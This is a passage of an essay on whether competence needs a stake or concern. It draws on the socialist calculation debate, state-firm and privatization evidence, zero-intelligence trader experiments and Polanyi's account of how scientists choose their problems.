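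Kirzner also insisted that alertness isn't a resource like labour, which a person can decide to use or hire out. This makes the theory harder to defend, because if nobody can choose to be more alert, it is unclear how a larger profit could produce more alertness. *Alertness, Action, and the Antecedents of Entrepreneurship* criticises Kirzner as inconsistent on this question of what leads to discovery. People also notice many things that don't benefit them, such as birds and other people's spelling mistakes. Interest in Kirzner's sense is probably one of several things that direct attention, along with curiosity.

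### Playing with other people's property

Mises thought that the managers' lack of ownership was fatal in itself. In a 1922 book, he called the prospect of profit the market's "mainspring". The British economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1934 that it wasn't enough for socialist managers to "play" at competition. (The Spanish economist Jesús Huerta de Soto, who is firmly on Mises's side, collects these passages in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution*.)

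Mises's example is a state bank that lends to whichever managers promise the highest return. The money would go to the most optimistic managers, and the cautious ones would get nothing. A private lender faces the same promises but risks its own capital and can claim repayment from a borrower who owns property. Hayek added that the state bank's borrowers would own no property, so the bank would bear all the risk.

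The manager of the screw factory shows the opposite danger. Suppose a search for a cheaper process costs $2,000 and has one chance in four of finding C, which would save $30,000 in the first year. On average the search saves $7,500, so it is well worth trying. But three times out of four it finds nothing, and the manager's average cost for the year rises from $10.00 to $10.20. Auditors then have to decide whether she wasted the money. Hayek pointed out that this means considering "what he might have done and ought to have done" as well as what the manager did. A sensible manager will therefore choose process A, because it is the easiest to defend afterwards.

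Dickinson expected managers to gamble if they weren't held responsible for losses, so he proposed bonuses to give them a share in the results. Hayek replied that the real problem would be excessive caution, because Dickinson wanted to treat losses as a sign of failure but not always profits as a sign of success. Both were right about different contracts, since managers will gamble if they share in gains but not losses, and avoid risk if they pay for losses but get little for gains.

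Defenders of Lange can point out that capitalist companies have the same problem. The salaried head of a large company usually owns a tiny fraction of it, and shareholders are no better than a planning board at telling bad luck from bad judgement. Yet these companies still find cheaper processes. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, asks whether calculation needs private property or only "several control", in which different people control different resources.

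Mises's side can answer that somebody still owns the company. Shareholders can sell, lenders can refuse to lend, and a rival who has found C can drive it out of business. (Computer scientists later built bankruptcy into collections of programs for much the same reason.) This answer is reasonable, but it is a large concession, because it means that the people doing the work, including most of the managers, don't need to be owners if there are pressures elsewhere in the system. The same was true of the chain from the peach shopper to the canner.

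Designing better incentives is also a good reply. The board could pay the screw manager 10% of whatever she saves, for five years. If she found C, she would earn $3,000 a year, so she might well look for it. The contract would give her a stake again, which supports the view that stakes matter but contradicts Mises's view that only ownership can provide one.

### A rule that says "search"

Lange could also have added a fourth rule requiring each manager to spend, say, 2% of revenue looking for cheaper processes. Many companies run their research departments in roughly this way, and most of the engineers in them work for a salary. The rule would get the money spent, but it wouldn't tell the manager which of the indefinitely many possible changes to the metal, the machines or the order of the steps to try. For a problem like this one, though, she may not need much guidance, because any process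 that makes a good screw for less than $10 is an improvement and anyone can recognise it. A thousand managers trying things more or less blindly might well find C.

The rule helps much less if customers would be happier with glue than with screws. A screw factory's accounts contain nothing about glue, and a search for cheaper screws would never turn it up. Bradley, following Kirzner, argues that Lange's managers choose the best means to given ends, while entrepreneurs question which ends and means to consider. A board could order managers to do that too, but it would be hard to specify what they should do.

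Drexler's AI services have a similar gap, because the services that train new tools run only when no existing tool covers the task. A lookup for a way to make screws finds process A, so no service develops a better process unless a customer asks for cheaper screws or some service is assigned to continually improve the others.

### Knowledge, incentive and concern

The managers in this debate could lack knowledge, incentive or concern, though the participants often wrote as if they lacked a single thing. Knowledge means having the facts, including facts about what other people want. Incentive means having a stake in acting on those facts. Concern means caring how things turn out, with or without a stake.

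Knowing about an opportunity, having a financial stake in it, and being motivated to look for it can easily occur separately. A worker on the night shift may know about process C and have nothing to gain by mentioning it. The owner may stand to make $30,000 from it but never have heard of it. An engineer who can't bear waste may spend her evenings looking for it although nobody will pay her.

Mises's 1920 argument and most of Hayek's 1940 argument were about knowledge, while the arguments about bonuses and state banks were about incentives. Kirzner connected the two by arguing that incentives affect what people come to know. Huerta de Soto goes furthest, claiming that the relevant information doesn't exist until somebody pursues a profit, and he criticises Hayek for conceding that competitive socialism was not impossible "in any absolute sense". The claim that the information doesn't exist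 seems too strong, because the night-shift worker's knowledge of C exists whether or not anyone can profit from it.

None of them tested the role of concern, since Lange's managers were human beings. They got no share of the profit, but they could still take pride in a well-run factory or be ashamed of a bad one, which is presumably why Hayek could grant that they would be anxious to produce cheaply. If Lange's economy had failed, it would have shown that goodwill and rules can't replace a stake, but very little about a system whose parts have neither a stake nor goodwill.

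### What happened in state firms

No country has adopted Lange's rules as he wrote them, so the evidence comes from economies that resemble his in some respects.

The Soviet Union had state-owned factories and salaried managers, but it relied on output targets more than on prices. According to the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, when a factory proposed a technical improvement, the planners added the expected savings to its target, and the manager paid a penalty if the factory then fell short. Managers held on to obsolete equipment, which a Moscow party secretary publicly complained about. These managers had a strong stake in the result, but it rewarded them for leaving C alone. This supports Hayek's worry about judging managers from above, though not his case against Lange's prices.

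Hungary came closer to Lange's proposal. From 1968 its state firms no longer had compulsory output targets and were supposed to pursue profit. The Hungarian economist János Kornai found that losses hardly restrained them, because the government nearly always rescued them with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. He called this a soft budget constraint. From the firms' accounts, Kornai and Ágnes Matits found that a firm's profit before taxes and subsidies had little to do with its profit afterwards, since the state took from successful firms and gave to failing ones. We can't tell from the accounts how the same firms would have behaved if the government had let some of them close. Governments also rescue private banks and carmakers, but soft budget constraints were far more common under state ownership.

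Sales of state firms since the 1980s come closer to a before-and-after test. In *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed the research, much of which compared each firm's results in the three years before its sale with those in the three years after. Firms usually became more profitable and more efficient. But governments may sell their healthiest firms first, and they often open markets to competition at about the same time, so the gains can't all be attributed to private ownership.

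J. David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy addressed part of this problem in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (2006). They followed nearly all the manufacturing firms that were originally state-owned in four countries, and used each firm's record before the sale to correct for the choice of which firms to sell. Private ownership raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3% in Russia. Firms sold to foreign investors gained more in all four countries, between 18% and 35%.

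A stake was not enough to produce gains in Russia. The new owners could keep what their firms earned, but many of them were the old managers and workers, with little money to invest and few competitors to fear. Such an owner can make more money by selling off the machinery than by looking for a cheaper way to use it.

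## Traders who bid at random: the zero-intelligence experiments

In the early 1990s Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a market whose traders, unlike Lange's managers with their factories, could not care about anything. They kept the rules and replaced the human traders with programs that picked prices at random. The programs allocated the goods about as well as business students did.

### Smith's classroom markets

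The rules came from the economist Vernon Smith, whose *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) described ten experiments, most of them with undergraduates. He divided a class at random into buyers and sellers and gave each student a card with a number that nobody else could see. A buyer's number was her private value for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's was the least he could accept for a unit, which served as its cost. Smith told the students not to trade at a loss and to think of the gap between the card and the price as their profit.

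Anyone could then shout a price at which they would buy or sell, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Deals were binding, and both students then sat out until the next round. When trading stopped, Smith started another round, or "day," with the same cards. Economists call this a double auction because sellers compete by lowering their prices while buyers compete by raising theirs.

In the first test, the buyers' cards and the sellers' cards each ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. Someone who could see all the cards could have calculated that supply matches demand at $2.00, with six units sold. The students could see only their own cards, but their average price rose from $1.80 on the first day to $2.03 on the fifth.

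Smith pointed out that the cards didn't guarantee this result. Each buyer could have traded with the seller whose card had the same number, and all eleven units would have sold with no profit for anyone. He thought the students improved by learning from one day to the next, and he couldn't imagine a real market approaching equilibrium in any other way.

### One line of code

Sunder was sceptical when newspapers blamed the 1987 stock market crash on computer trading, and he set up a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University, as he recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023). His students traded by hand in a double auction, then struggled to write programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of strategy. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and the value of its next unit, and a seller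 asked a random price between its cost and $200. The program had no memory and did not respond to other traders' bids.

Twelve copies of this program achieved around 99% of the possible gains from trade, nearly the same as the students did. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a mistake and spent months checking. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports the full experiment. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, a review of the research that followed. There were five markets with different values and costs, and each had twelve traders. Gode and Sunder ran every market with three kinds of trader and measured allocative efficiency, the gains from trade that the traders achieved as a share of the largest possible gains.

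| Traders | How they chose prices | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate business students | However they liked | Close to 99% | Settled quickly near equilibrium |
| Constrained programs | At random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% | Noisy, drifting toward equilibrium within each day |
| Unconstrained programs | At random from 1 to 200, whatever their value or cost | Below 90% | No tendency to settle |

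Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". They considered the rule against trading at a loss part of that structure, like a shop's refusal to hand over goods that a customer can't pay for.

Gode and Sunder later found, in *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003), that programs bidding at random also reproduce some behaviour that looks strategic. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, because it forbids nothing that traders would want to do, but in the laboratory it does. Experimenters had attributed this to people adjusting their strategies. Gode and Sunder's programs had no strategy to adjust, and they produced many of the same effects, though not all.

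### How random bids find good trades

Suppose four buyers value a unit at $10, $8, $6 and $2, and four sellers have costs of $1, $3, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers. These buyers' values add up to $24 and the sellers' costs to $9, so the gain is $15. Who trades with whom within that group doesn't change the total, and neither does the price, which only moves money from buyer to seller.

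If every unit trades, the values total $26 and the costs $18, so the gain is only $8, or 53% of the maximum. This can happen even when traders are barred from taking losses. The $10 buyer could deal with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $5 seller, the $6 buyer with the $3 seller and the $2 buyer with the $1 seller, and all eight would profit. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a similar example with five traders on each side, where a bad pairing captures only 33% of the maximum even though no one trades at a loss.

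A single bad trade can reduce the total gain. If the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, they gain $1 between them. The other traders can then gain at most $10, if the $8 and $6 buyers trade with the $1 and $3 sellers. The total is $11, or 73% of the maximum.

A constrained program rarely makes this trade, although it isn't designed to avoid it. If prices can go up to $20, then on each try the $10 buyer's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, and the $9 seller's asking price anywhere from $9 to $20. They can agree only if the asking price is below $10 and the bid is above the asking price, which happens about once in 220 tries. The same buyer agrees with the $1 seller, whose asking price can be anywhere from $1 to $20, about once in five tries. The good trade is therefore nearly fifty times as likely as the bad one.

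Unconstrained programs pick prices at random from the whole range, regardless of the values or costs on their cards. Any buyer and seller therefore agree on a price half the time, and a seller whose cost is $9 is as likely to make a sale as one whose cost is $1. Given enough time, everyone trades, and the market ends up at 53% efficiency.

The auction's rules also matter, and Sunder works out how much each one contributes. Suppose one unit is for sale and costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at $1, and many others value it at a smaller amount, β. If an official assigns the unit by lottery, it almost certainly goes to one of the others, so the efficiency is about β, which can be close to zero.

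Now let the highest bid win, with everyone bidding at random up to their own value. In a large crowd, somebody will bid very nearly β. The $1 buyer wins by bidding more than that, which has a probability of 1 − β, and otherwise the unit goes to someone who values it at β. The expected efficiency is

(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

Expected efficiency is lowest, at 75%, when β is one half. If the crowd values the unit very little, it rarely wins. If it values the unit nearly as much as the $1 buyer does, it often wins, but little is lost when it does. No program computes this tradeoff. By Sunder's calculation, letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum from 75% to 81%.

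### Who enforces the bar on losses?

The programs did much worse without the ban on losses, so it matters a lot whether that ban comes from the market or from the traders. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2021) that no market could impose it.

An auctioneer has good reason to stop people from bidding more money than they have. But auction rules don't prevent a buyer with $500 in the bank from bidding $200 for a unit she values at $10, and the auctioneer would be happy to take the money. To keep her bids below $10, the organisers would have to find out what the unit was worth to her and take away any money she had above that amount. In real markets she bids less than $10 because she doesn't want to lose money.

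So the ban on trading at a loss describes how a trader behaves. Game theorists call it individual rationality, which means refusing any deal that would leave you worse off. The economists Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved in 1975 that traders who make random proposals subject to this condition will eventually reach an efficient result if they can keep trading. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the efficiency comes from the traders' behaviour and not just from the rules of the auction.

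Tubaro takes a middle position and credits the programs with "more-than-zero-intelligence" because they try to gain something, though not as much as possible. Nineteenth-century economists imagined buyers the same way. She adds that Gode and Sunder gave the programs a second kind of intelligence by making those with several units to buy get the most valuable first. Duffy had pointed out in his survey, *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, that a double auction doesn't require this.

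Tubaro illustrates the assumption behind this ordering with an example from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the value of public works in the 1840s. A householder would pay 50 francs for each of his first two hectolitres of water, which meet his personal needs. He values each of the next two at 20 francs for scrubbing the house, the next six at 10 for watering the garden, and the last eighty at 1 franc for running a fountain. If a tax raises the price, he gives up the fountain first. Giving up drinking water to keep the fountain running would be a serious mistake, but Gode and Sunder's programs could not make it because the experimenters had already put the units in order.

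In his 2023 account, Sunder accepts some of this. He says he and Gode assume traders who "have the judgment to avoid losses", and he concludes that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough for an efficient market. In 1993 they had made the stronger claim that motivation didn't matter. He still thinks the condition is so weak that it is hard to distinguish from a market's ordinary rules about settling accounts.

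I think Gjerstad and Shachat are right about who enforces the ban on bidding above value, but that doesn't mean the programs care about anything. A constrained buyer follows a rule not to bid above a number, and it cares no more about losing money than an unconstrained one does. The critics have shown that the traders' bids must respect their values, which a program can do without wanting anything.

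### What the random traders get wrong

Efficiency measures only who ends up with the goods, and the programs do much worse than people on prices. Gjerstad and Shachat reran the markets and found that prices within a day had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 with constrained programs and 1.70 with human traders. Prices do tend to approach equilibrium during the day, because the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers with the lowest costs leave early, which narrows the range of prices the rest can agree on. But the programs carry nothing over to the next day, so prices start out just as scattered. Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would call a wheat market settled if the first buyer of the day paid $624, the next $371 and the third $736, and much the same happened every day.

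Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can miss equilibrium by a predictable amount when supply and demand aren't mirror images of each other. In their view, Gode and Sunder's prices matched equilibrium because of the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen.

Smith's fourth test shows why. Every seller had a card for $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. No seller could go below it, so prices could differ from $3.10 only by being higher, and random programs would keep averaging more than $3.10 however long they traded.

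Smith's students had trouble with this market too. When they traded without real money, prices got stuck at around $3.30, because sellers saw little point in a deal with no profit. Smith then ran the same market with real money, paying each trader their profit and, it seems, an extra five cents per deal. By the third day every unit sold for exactly $3.10. Small payments corrected the price in this market, though the unpaid students had still sold nine of the ten units that theory predicted.

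Very little learning is needed to correct the prices. Cliff and Bruten gave their programs an elementary form of machine learning and got results much closer to those of people. Gjerstad and Shachat report a standard deviation of 1.74 for programs that use past bids to estimate how likely an offer is to succeed. These programs don't care about anything either, but unlike the random ones, they aim for the largest expected profit.

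The 99% figure also depends on a rule that Gode and Sunder mentioned as a simplification. In their auction, each sale cancelled all the other open bids and offers, so the programs had to pick new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated markets of 200 constrained programs with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it, and every run with the rule was more efficient than any run without it.

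Without the cancelling rule, a program is stuck with a bad offer, because each program gets only one turn. A person who saw the market moving away from her bid would change it, and the rule makes up for the programs' inability to do this. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that cancelling only some of the offers can work about as well. This supports Gode and Sunder's view that a market's structure accounts for much of its efficiency, but someone still has to find the right structure.

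### What was on the cards

The simplest reading is that a market's structure can replace its traders' concern for the outcome. Unlike the programs, the students wanted to do well, but both groups allocated the goods in nearly the same way, and the students' motivation made little visible difference to efficiency.

The philosopher Andy Clark used the result in this way in "Minds and Markets", a chapter of his 1997 book *Being There*. Clark argues that people arrange their surroundings so that they can act well without much thought, and he calls such arrangements scaffolding. Standard economic theory predicts the behaviour of competing firms better than that of supermarket shoppers, which Clark attributes to the much tighter scaffolding around firms. Individual thinking hardly matters unless the institution leaves people many ways to go wrong.

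Shaun Gallagher, Antonio Mastrogiorgio and Enrico Petracca think that this makes the participants too passive. In a 2019 article they describe markets as cognitive institutions, meaning social arrangements that people think with, as they do with a legal system. On their account, a market exists because buyers and sellers keep dealing with one another, rather than as a fixed frame that they step into, and their ability to decide for themselves develops in those dealings. The random programs don't refute this, since Gode and Sunder took a finished institution from Smith and put programs in the places he had made for people. They don't confirm it either, since the auction ran well without any participant who understood what a deal was.

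The other reading is that Gode and Sunder built the concern into the values and costs they assigned to the programs. Neither kind of program wanted anything, and both had values and costs, but only the constrained programs' bids depended on them. For the market to work, bids had to reflect how much the unit was worth, but the traders didn't need any part in deciding that.

The experimenters decided how much the unit was worth to each buyer. If they had swapped the $10 card and the $2 card, the unit would usually have gone to the other buyer, and the market would have been just as efficient. If they had chosen the values at random, the programs would still have scored highly, but the score would not have measured whether the right people had the goods.

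The canner in the tin market has to work out what tin is worth, and Dupuit's householder has to know that drinking matters more than fountains. The experiments start with such values already set. They show that getting from private values to a good allocation requires very little of the traders. Both readings are therefore partly correct, the first about this last step and the second about where the values came from.

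This gives the argument from precedent real but narrow support. If people's valuations are already available as numbers, a collection of parts that want nothing can use them to allocate goods almost perfectly. An AI system that shares out computing time among customers who have said what they would pay is in much the same position. But the experiment couldn't show whether the programs had open-ended competence, because Gode and Sunder had fixed the good, the rules and the task. A program couldn't ask whether anyone would prefer a different good. It couldn't even buy cheaply and sell at a higher price, as Kirzner's entrepreneur does, because the experiment didn't allow resale.

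Some laboratory markets allow resale, and in those no card tells traders what the asset is worth. Ladley describes experiments in which people trade an asset that pays a dividend after each period and has a fixed price at the end. Its value can be calculated and falls steadily, but people often pay more than that early on, and then the price crashes. John Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced this pattern with programs, but purely random bidding was not enough. They had to tie the bids partly to an anchor and make the programs less likely to buy as time went on. When traders had to judge for themselves what something was worth, how they judged it affected the result, and people often judged badly.

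## Scientists choosing their own problems: Polanyi's republic of science

Gode and Sunder assigned their random traders a value for each unit, but scientists have to judge for themselves what a problem is worth. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists can nevertheless advance science as fast as possible by choosing their own problems, with no one directing them.

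Like Hayek, Polanyi argued against planners. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry*, Kaaronen (2018) quotes Polanyi's recollection of meeting the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin in Moscow in 1935. Bukharin told him that pure science was a symptom of class society, and that under socialism scientists would turn to the problems of the current Five-Year Plan of their own accord.

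### The jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi starts with a test of whether people are cooperating. If they are, the group will achieve less when its members cannot see what the others are doing. People shelling peas shell just as many when they are apart. Isolated scientists could work for a while on the problems that existing results suggest, but they would soon run out of good ones, because new problems come largely from other people's results.

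He then imagines a group that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing up the pieces doesn't work, because few of the pieces in each share fit together. Giving everyone a complete copy is hardly better than leaving the job to the fastest person. The group gains much only if everyone works on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that when someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A director would slow them down to the speed of one person, since everyone else would be waiting for instructions.

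Polanyi calls this coordination by "mutual adjustment" and considers the market a special case of it. The users of tin adjust to one another through prices, and scientists do so through published results.

The puzzle illustrates cooperation better than it illustrates science. Somebody has already made the picture and cut it up, and a piece either fits or doesn't. A helper with no interest in the picture could fill a gap by trying loose pieces one after another, which would take about 500 tries at the start of a 1,000-piece puzzle. A hundred such helpers would be faster, and much like the random traders, with the shapes of the pieces serving the same purpose as the cards. Polanyi conceded in 1951, as Kaaronen explains, that a jigsaw has a final solution and science doesn't. Scientists therefore need another way to tell where the gaps are and whether a piece fits.

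### Plausible, valuable and surprising

They do it, according to Polanyi, by judging one another's work against shared standards of merit. He lists three:

- Plausibility. Journals turn down papers whose conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge.
- Scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject itself. Polanyi finds the objects of physics dull, but physics makes up for this with its accuracy and scope. Biology is less accurate, but living things are more interesting.
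- Originality, or how much a discovery surprises other scientists. The discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious, although it had no great importance for the rest of science.

Judging research by its plausibility and scientific value rewards scientists for conforming, while judging it by its originality rewards them for dissent. Polanyi thinks science needs this tension. Scientists won't take a paper seriously unless it agrees with most of what they believe, but a paper that agrees with all of it has nothing new to offer. Only a few of the indefinitely many things a chemist could measure are likely to meet both demands.

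In June 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published some simple experiments in its *Proceedings*. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it energies of up to a hundred electron volts, when chemical reactions typically involve only a few per atom. Polanyi writes that this result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked about it shrugged. They couldn't find anything wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi later suggested an explanation for Rayleigh's measurements and concluded that the physicists had missed nothing.

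Unlike Dennett's R2D1, the physicists could leave something unexamined. But this is a single case, and Polanyi chose it knowing how it had turned out. The same habit can lead scientists to neglect true results. Polanyi mentions that quantum theory, which Max Planck discovered in 1900, took eleven years to win final acceptance.

### An opinion that nobody holds

No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but Polanyi argues that these standards can still apply to the whole because scientists can judge parts of the fields next to their own. An astronomer can judge some spectroscopy, a spectroscopist some physical chemistry, a physical chemist some biochemistry and a biochemist some medicine. Scientists come to agree about what good work looks like where their competence overlaps. Polanyi calls these areas overlapping neighbourhoods, and he thinks agreement spreads through them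 until the same standards apply "all the way from astronomy to medicine".

Scientific opinion is therefore an opinion "not held by any single human mind". Each scientist holds a fragment of it and accepts the rest at second hand. An astronomer, for example, trusts medical researchers because scientists whose work she can judge trust other scientists who can judge medical research.

A common standard of merit guides the allocation of research effort roughly as a common price guides the allocation of tin. If journals in one field accepted much weaker papers than journals in another, too much effort would go into the first field. Funders should move money from fields where it produces little merit to fields where it produces more. This rule is close to Hayek's condition that tin and aluminium must trade off at the same rate in every factory.

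However, agreement between neighbours doesn't guarantee agreement at a distance. In some regions, people in each village understand the dialect of the next one, but people from opposite ends can't understand each other. If each field were 10% more lenient than the last, nobody working on a border might notice, but after ten steps the standard would be about 2.6 times as lenient. Each field borders several others, and people who work across many fields, such as statisticians, probably limit the drift. Still, Polanyi asserts that the standards are uniform without measuring whether they are.

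### What the members must bring

Unlike prices, published results inform people without giving them a reason to act, as Polanyi points out. A chemist who ignores a new paper doesn't get a bill. Scientists must therefore find their motive elsewhere, and in Polanyi's account it comes from professional standards, which they learn from their teachers and make their own. (Many also want recognition, which a scientist can pursue without caring much about the answer.)

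These standards don't tell a particular scientist which problem to take up. A problem that is too easy wastes some of her ability, and one that is too hard wastes all of it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin had observed that people never become fully involved in either kind. Polanyi concludes that scientists should follow the line of "greatest ego-involvement", the one that excites them most and best holds their attention. He adds that they shouldn't avoid a deeper problem just because it might waste materials or assistants' time.

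Excitement here indicates whether a problem suits the person working on it. A program could get much the same guidance by estimating its own chances of success and choosing problems of moderate difficulty. If that were all Polanyi meant, science could do without concern, as the double auction could.

But he also writes that discovery "comes only to a mind immersed in its pursuit", which seems to apply to finding problems as well as solving them. As Kaaronen explains, Polanyi thought that scientists sense where a good problem lies before they can say why, and he called this kind of unstated understanding tacit knowledge. A program that picks from a list of problems needs someone to write the list. Polanyi gives little argument that only a being with concerns could write it, perhaps because nothing else could have done so in 1962.

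Polanyi also thinks that outsiders can't set the research agenda, because nobody can foresee what an answer will be good for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story shows how hard it is to predict the uses of science, but not that directing research is useless, since a large government project with a fixed goal built the bomb. Polanyi accepts such projects in emergencies, and he deliberately leaves industrial and government laboratories out of his account.

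Science differs from the market as a precedent because Hayek's traders needn't agree about ends, while Polanyi's scientists largely do. Nobody directs the scientists' work as a whole, but they are explorers who "strive towards a hidden reality, for the sake of intellectual satisfaction", and a shared tradition teaches them what counts as progress. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension between the traditional community and the intellectual marketplace that Polanyi describes. Polanyi himself held that the scientific community embodies the higher principle, which reduces to the market when applied to material goods.

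### Results that can be wrong

John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, argued that people have to give a damn to do science. His argument starts from what it takes for a finding to be mistaken. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on Haugeland's book *Having Thought*, explains it with an example like the following.

A hiker sees a deer across a valley, walks closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only if she believes that deer don't turn into cows. Haugeland calls recognising animals a mundane skill. Noticing that a combination of findings is impossible is what he calls a constitutive skill, because the standards it relies on determine what the findings are about. The hiker must also be committed to those standards. If she dropped the rule about deer whenever her sightings conflicted with it, none of them could count as an error.

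Polanyi needs scientific opinion to be capable of error, and Haugeland explains how it can be. Findings that are impossible together can show that an accepted result is mistaken. By contrast, if everybody treats a nod as a greeting, it is one, and they can't all be wrong about it. Science would be like this if merit were simply whatever scientists agreed to admire.

Haugeland, interviewed by Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), concluded that a person who "didn't give a damn about such internal conflicts" could not be a scientist. Most research depends on what he called ordinary responsibility, the effort to bring theory and observation into agreement. Occasionally that effort keeps failing, and scientists then need a deeper responsibility, the readiness to give up the whole theory.

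Polanyi's physicists don't fit this description very well. They faced a conflict between a respectable experiment and their theories and left it unresolved. Haugeland could say that they were committed to resolving the conflicts that mattered. But then they were relying on something other than commitment to judge which ones mattered, since a scientist who chased every conflict would be as stuck as R2D1.

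*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* raises another difficulty for Haugeland's account, on which constitutive standards can prove unworkable but never false. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats, when it would be more natural to say that people had been wrong about cats. The same problem arises with Aristotle's followers and Galileo's, who seem to have disagreed about one world rather than described two.

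A program can check sightings against a rule about deer and flag the conflicts. Haugeland would reply that a person can decide a rule no longer deserves to be followed, while a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Even if he is right, the difference matters mainly in crises. By his own account, most research needs only the ordinary effort to make theory and observation agree, and he says less about why that effort has to come from someone who cares.

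### Fodor's model of the mind

Jerry Fodor compared relevance to science in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he used science as a model of how individuals decide what to believe. He thought psychologists could make progress on perception because each perceptual system draws on a limited store of information. Deciding what to believe has no such limit and is hard to observe, but scientists do something similar in public when they test hypotheses.

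Fodor picked out two features of scientific confirmation. The first is that evidence can come from anywhere. Tree rings belong to botany, for example, but astronomers can use the carbon in them to study the sun's past activity. The second is that how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the whole body of belief, including whether the hypothesis makes the rest simpler. Nobody could say how scientists take account of everything at once, and Fodor doubted that anyone would soon explain how a mind does it.

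*Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) discusses one of Fodor's later examples. Fodor defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching on the refrigerator therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe, and a thinker has to know to ignore all of these changes.

Sperber and Wilson reply that Fodor's standard is too high, because nobody considers all the relevant evidence. Someone cooking for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and has complained about always getting kedgeree, so he makes osso bucco, forgetting that she once said you can't find good veal any more. People attend to whatever changes their beliefs most for the least effort, and they tend to stop when the returns fall. They ignore fridgeons because nothing further follows from something being a fridgeon.

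In Sperber and Wilson's account, several lines of thought compete for a person's attention, much as in a market, and the one with the greatest expected relevance wins. They accept that this method drops some ideas with great hidden potential. They put an isolated person's chances of making a true scientific discovery at zero. Lasting collective enterprises such as science come closer to Fodor's standard because people can tell one another what they have found to be relevant.

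This helps the argument from precedent. Fodor used the scientific community as a model of a single mind, but if Sperber and Wilson are right, the community does something that no single mind can. One scientist can neglect a piece of evidence and another can take it up decades later, provided someone has published it. The community can do this because it has many people, plenty of time and a shared record, whatever its members care about. Caring may still help when the effort-saving thinker Sperber and Wilson describe would give up, since people sometimes make discoveries by continuing after their work has stopped producing results.

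### Whether the community is a knower or an agent

An opinion that no individual holds sounds like the opinion of a larger mind. If science were such a mind, with its own goals, it would not be an example of competence without a unified agent.

The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in *Social Knowing* (2010) that a scientific community can know something that none of its members knows. In his example, a scientist in an unfashionable field publishes a discovery. Years later, after the scientist has died and the paper's few readers have died or forgotten it, a researcher in another field finds it through the indexes and builds on it. Bird thinks the community knew the result all along, because anyone who needed it could find it in the literature. One could also say that while the paper was forgotten, the library contained the result but nobody knew it.

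But a community that knows things isn't necessarily an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), require an agent to have beliefs and goals and to be able to act on them. They also show how hard it can be for a group to hold consistent beliefs. Suppose three physicists vote on a result like Rayleigh's:

| | The experiment was sound | If it was sound, the energies are real | The energies are real |
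|---|---|---|---|
| First physicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second physicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third physicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each physicist is consistent, but the majority accepts two statements and rejects what follows from them. A committee can avoid this by voting only on those two statements and accepting whatever follows. A laboratory or a company board can adopt this procedure and become something like an agent. Physics as a whole has no such procedure, and papers that contradict each other can stay in the literature for years.

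Polanyi describes an attempt to make a scientific community act as a single agent. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed government money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved more support. The Society's committees drew up lists, and Polanyi, who worked on the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial. The Society's final letter singled out seven proposals for new schools of research, one of them in analytical chemistry. Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, and nobody there ever mentioned that proposal to him.

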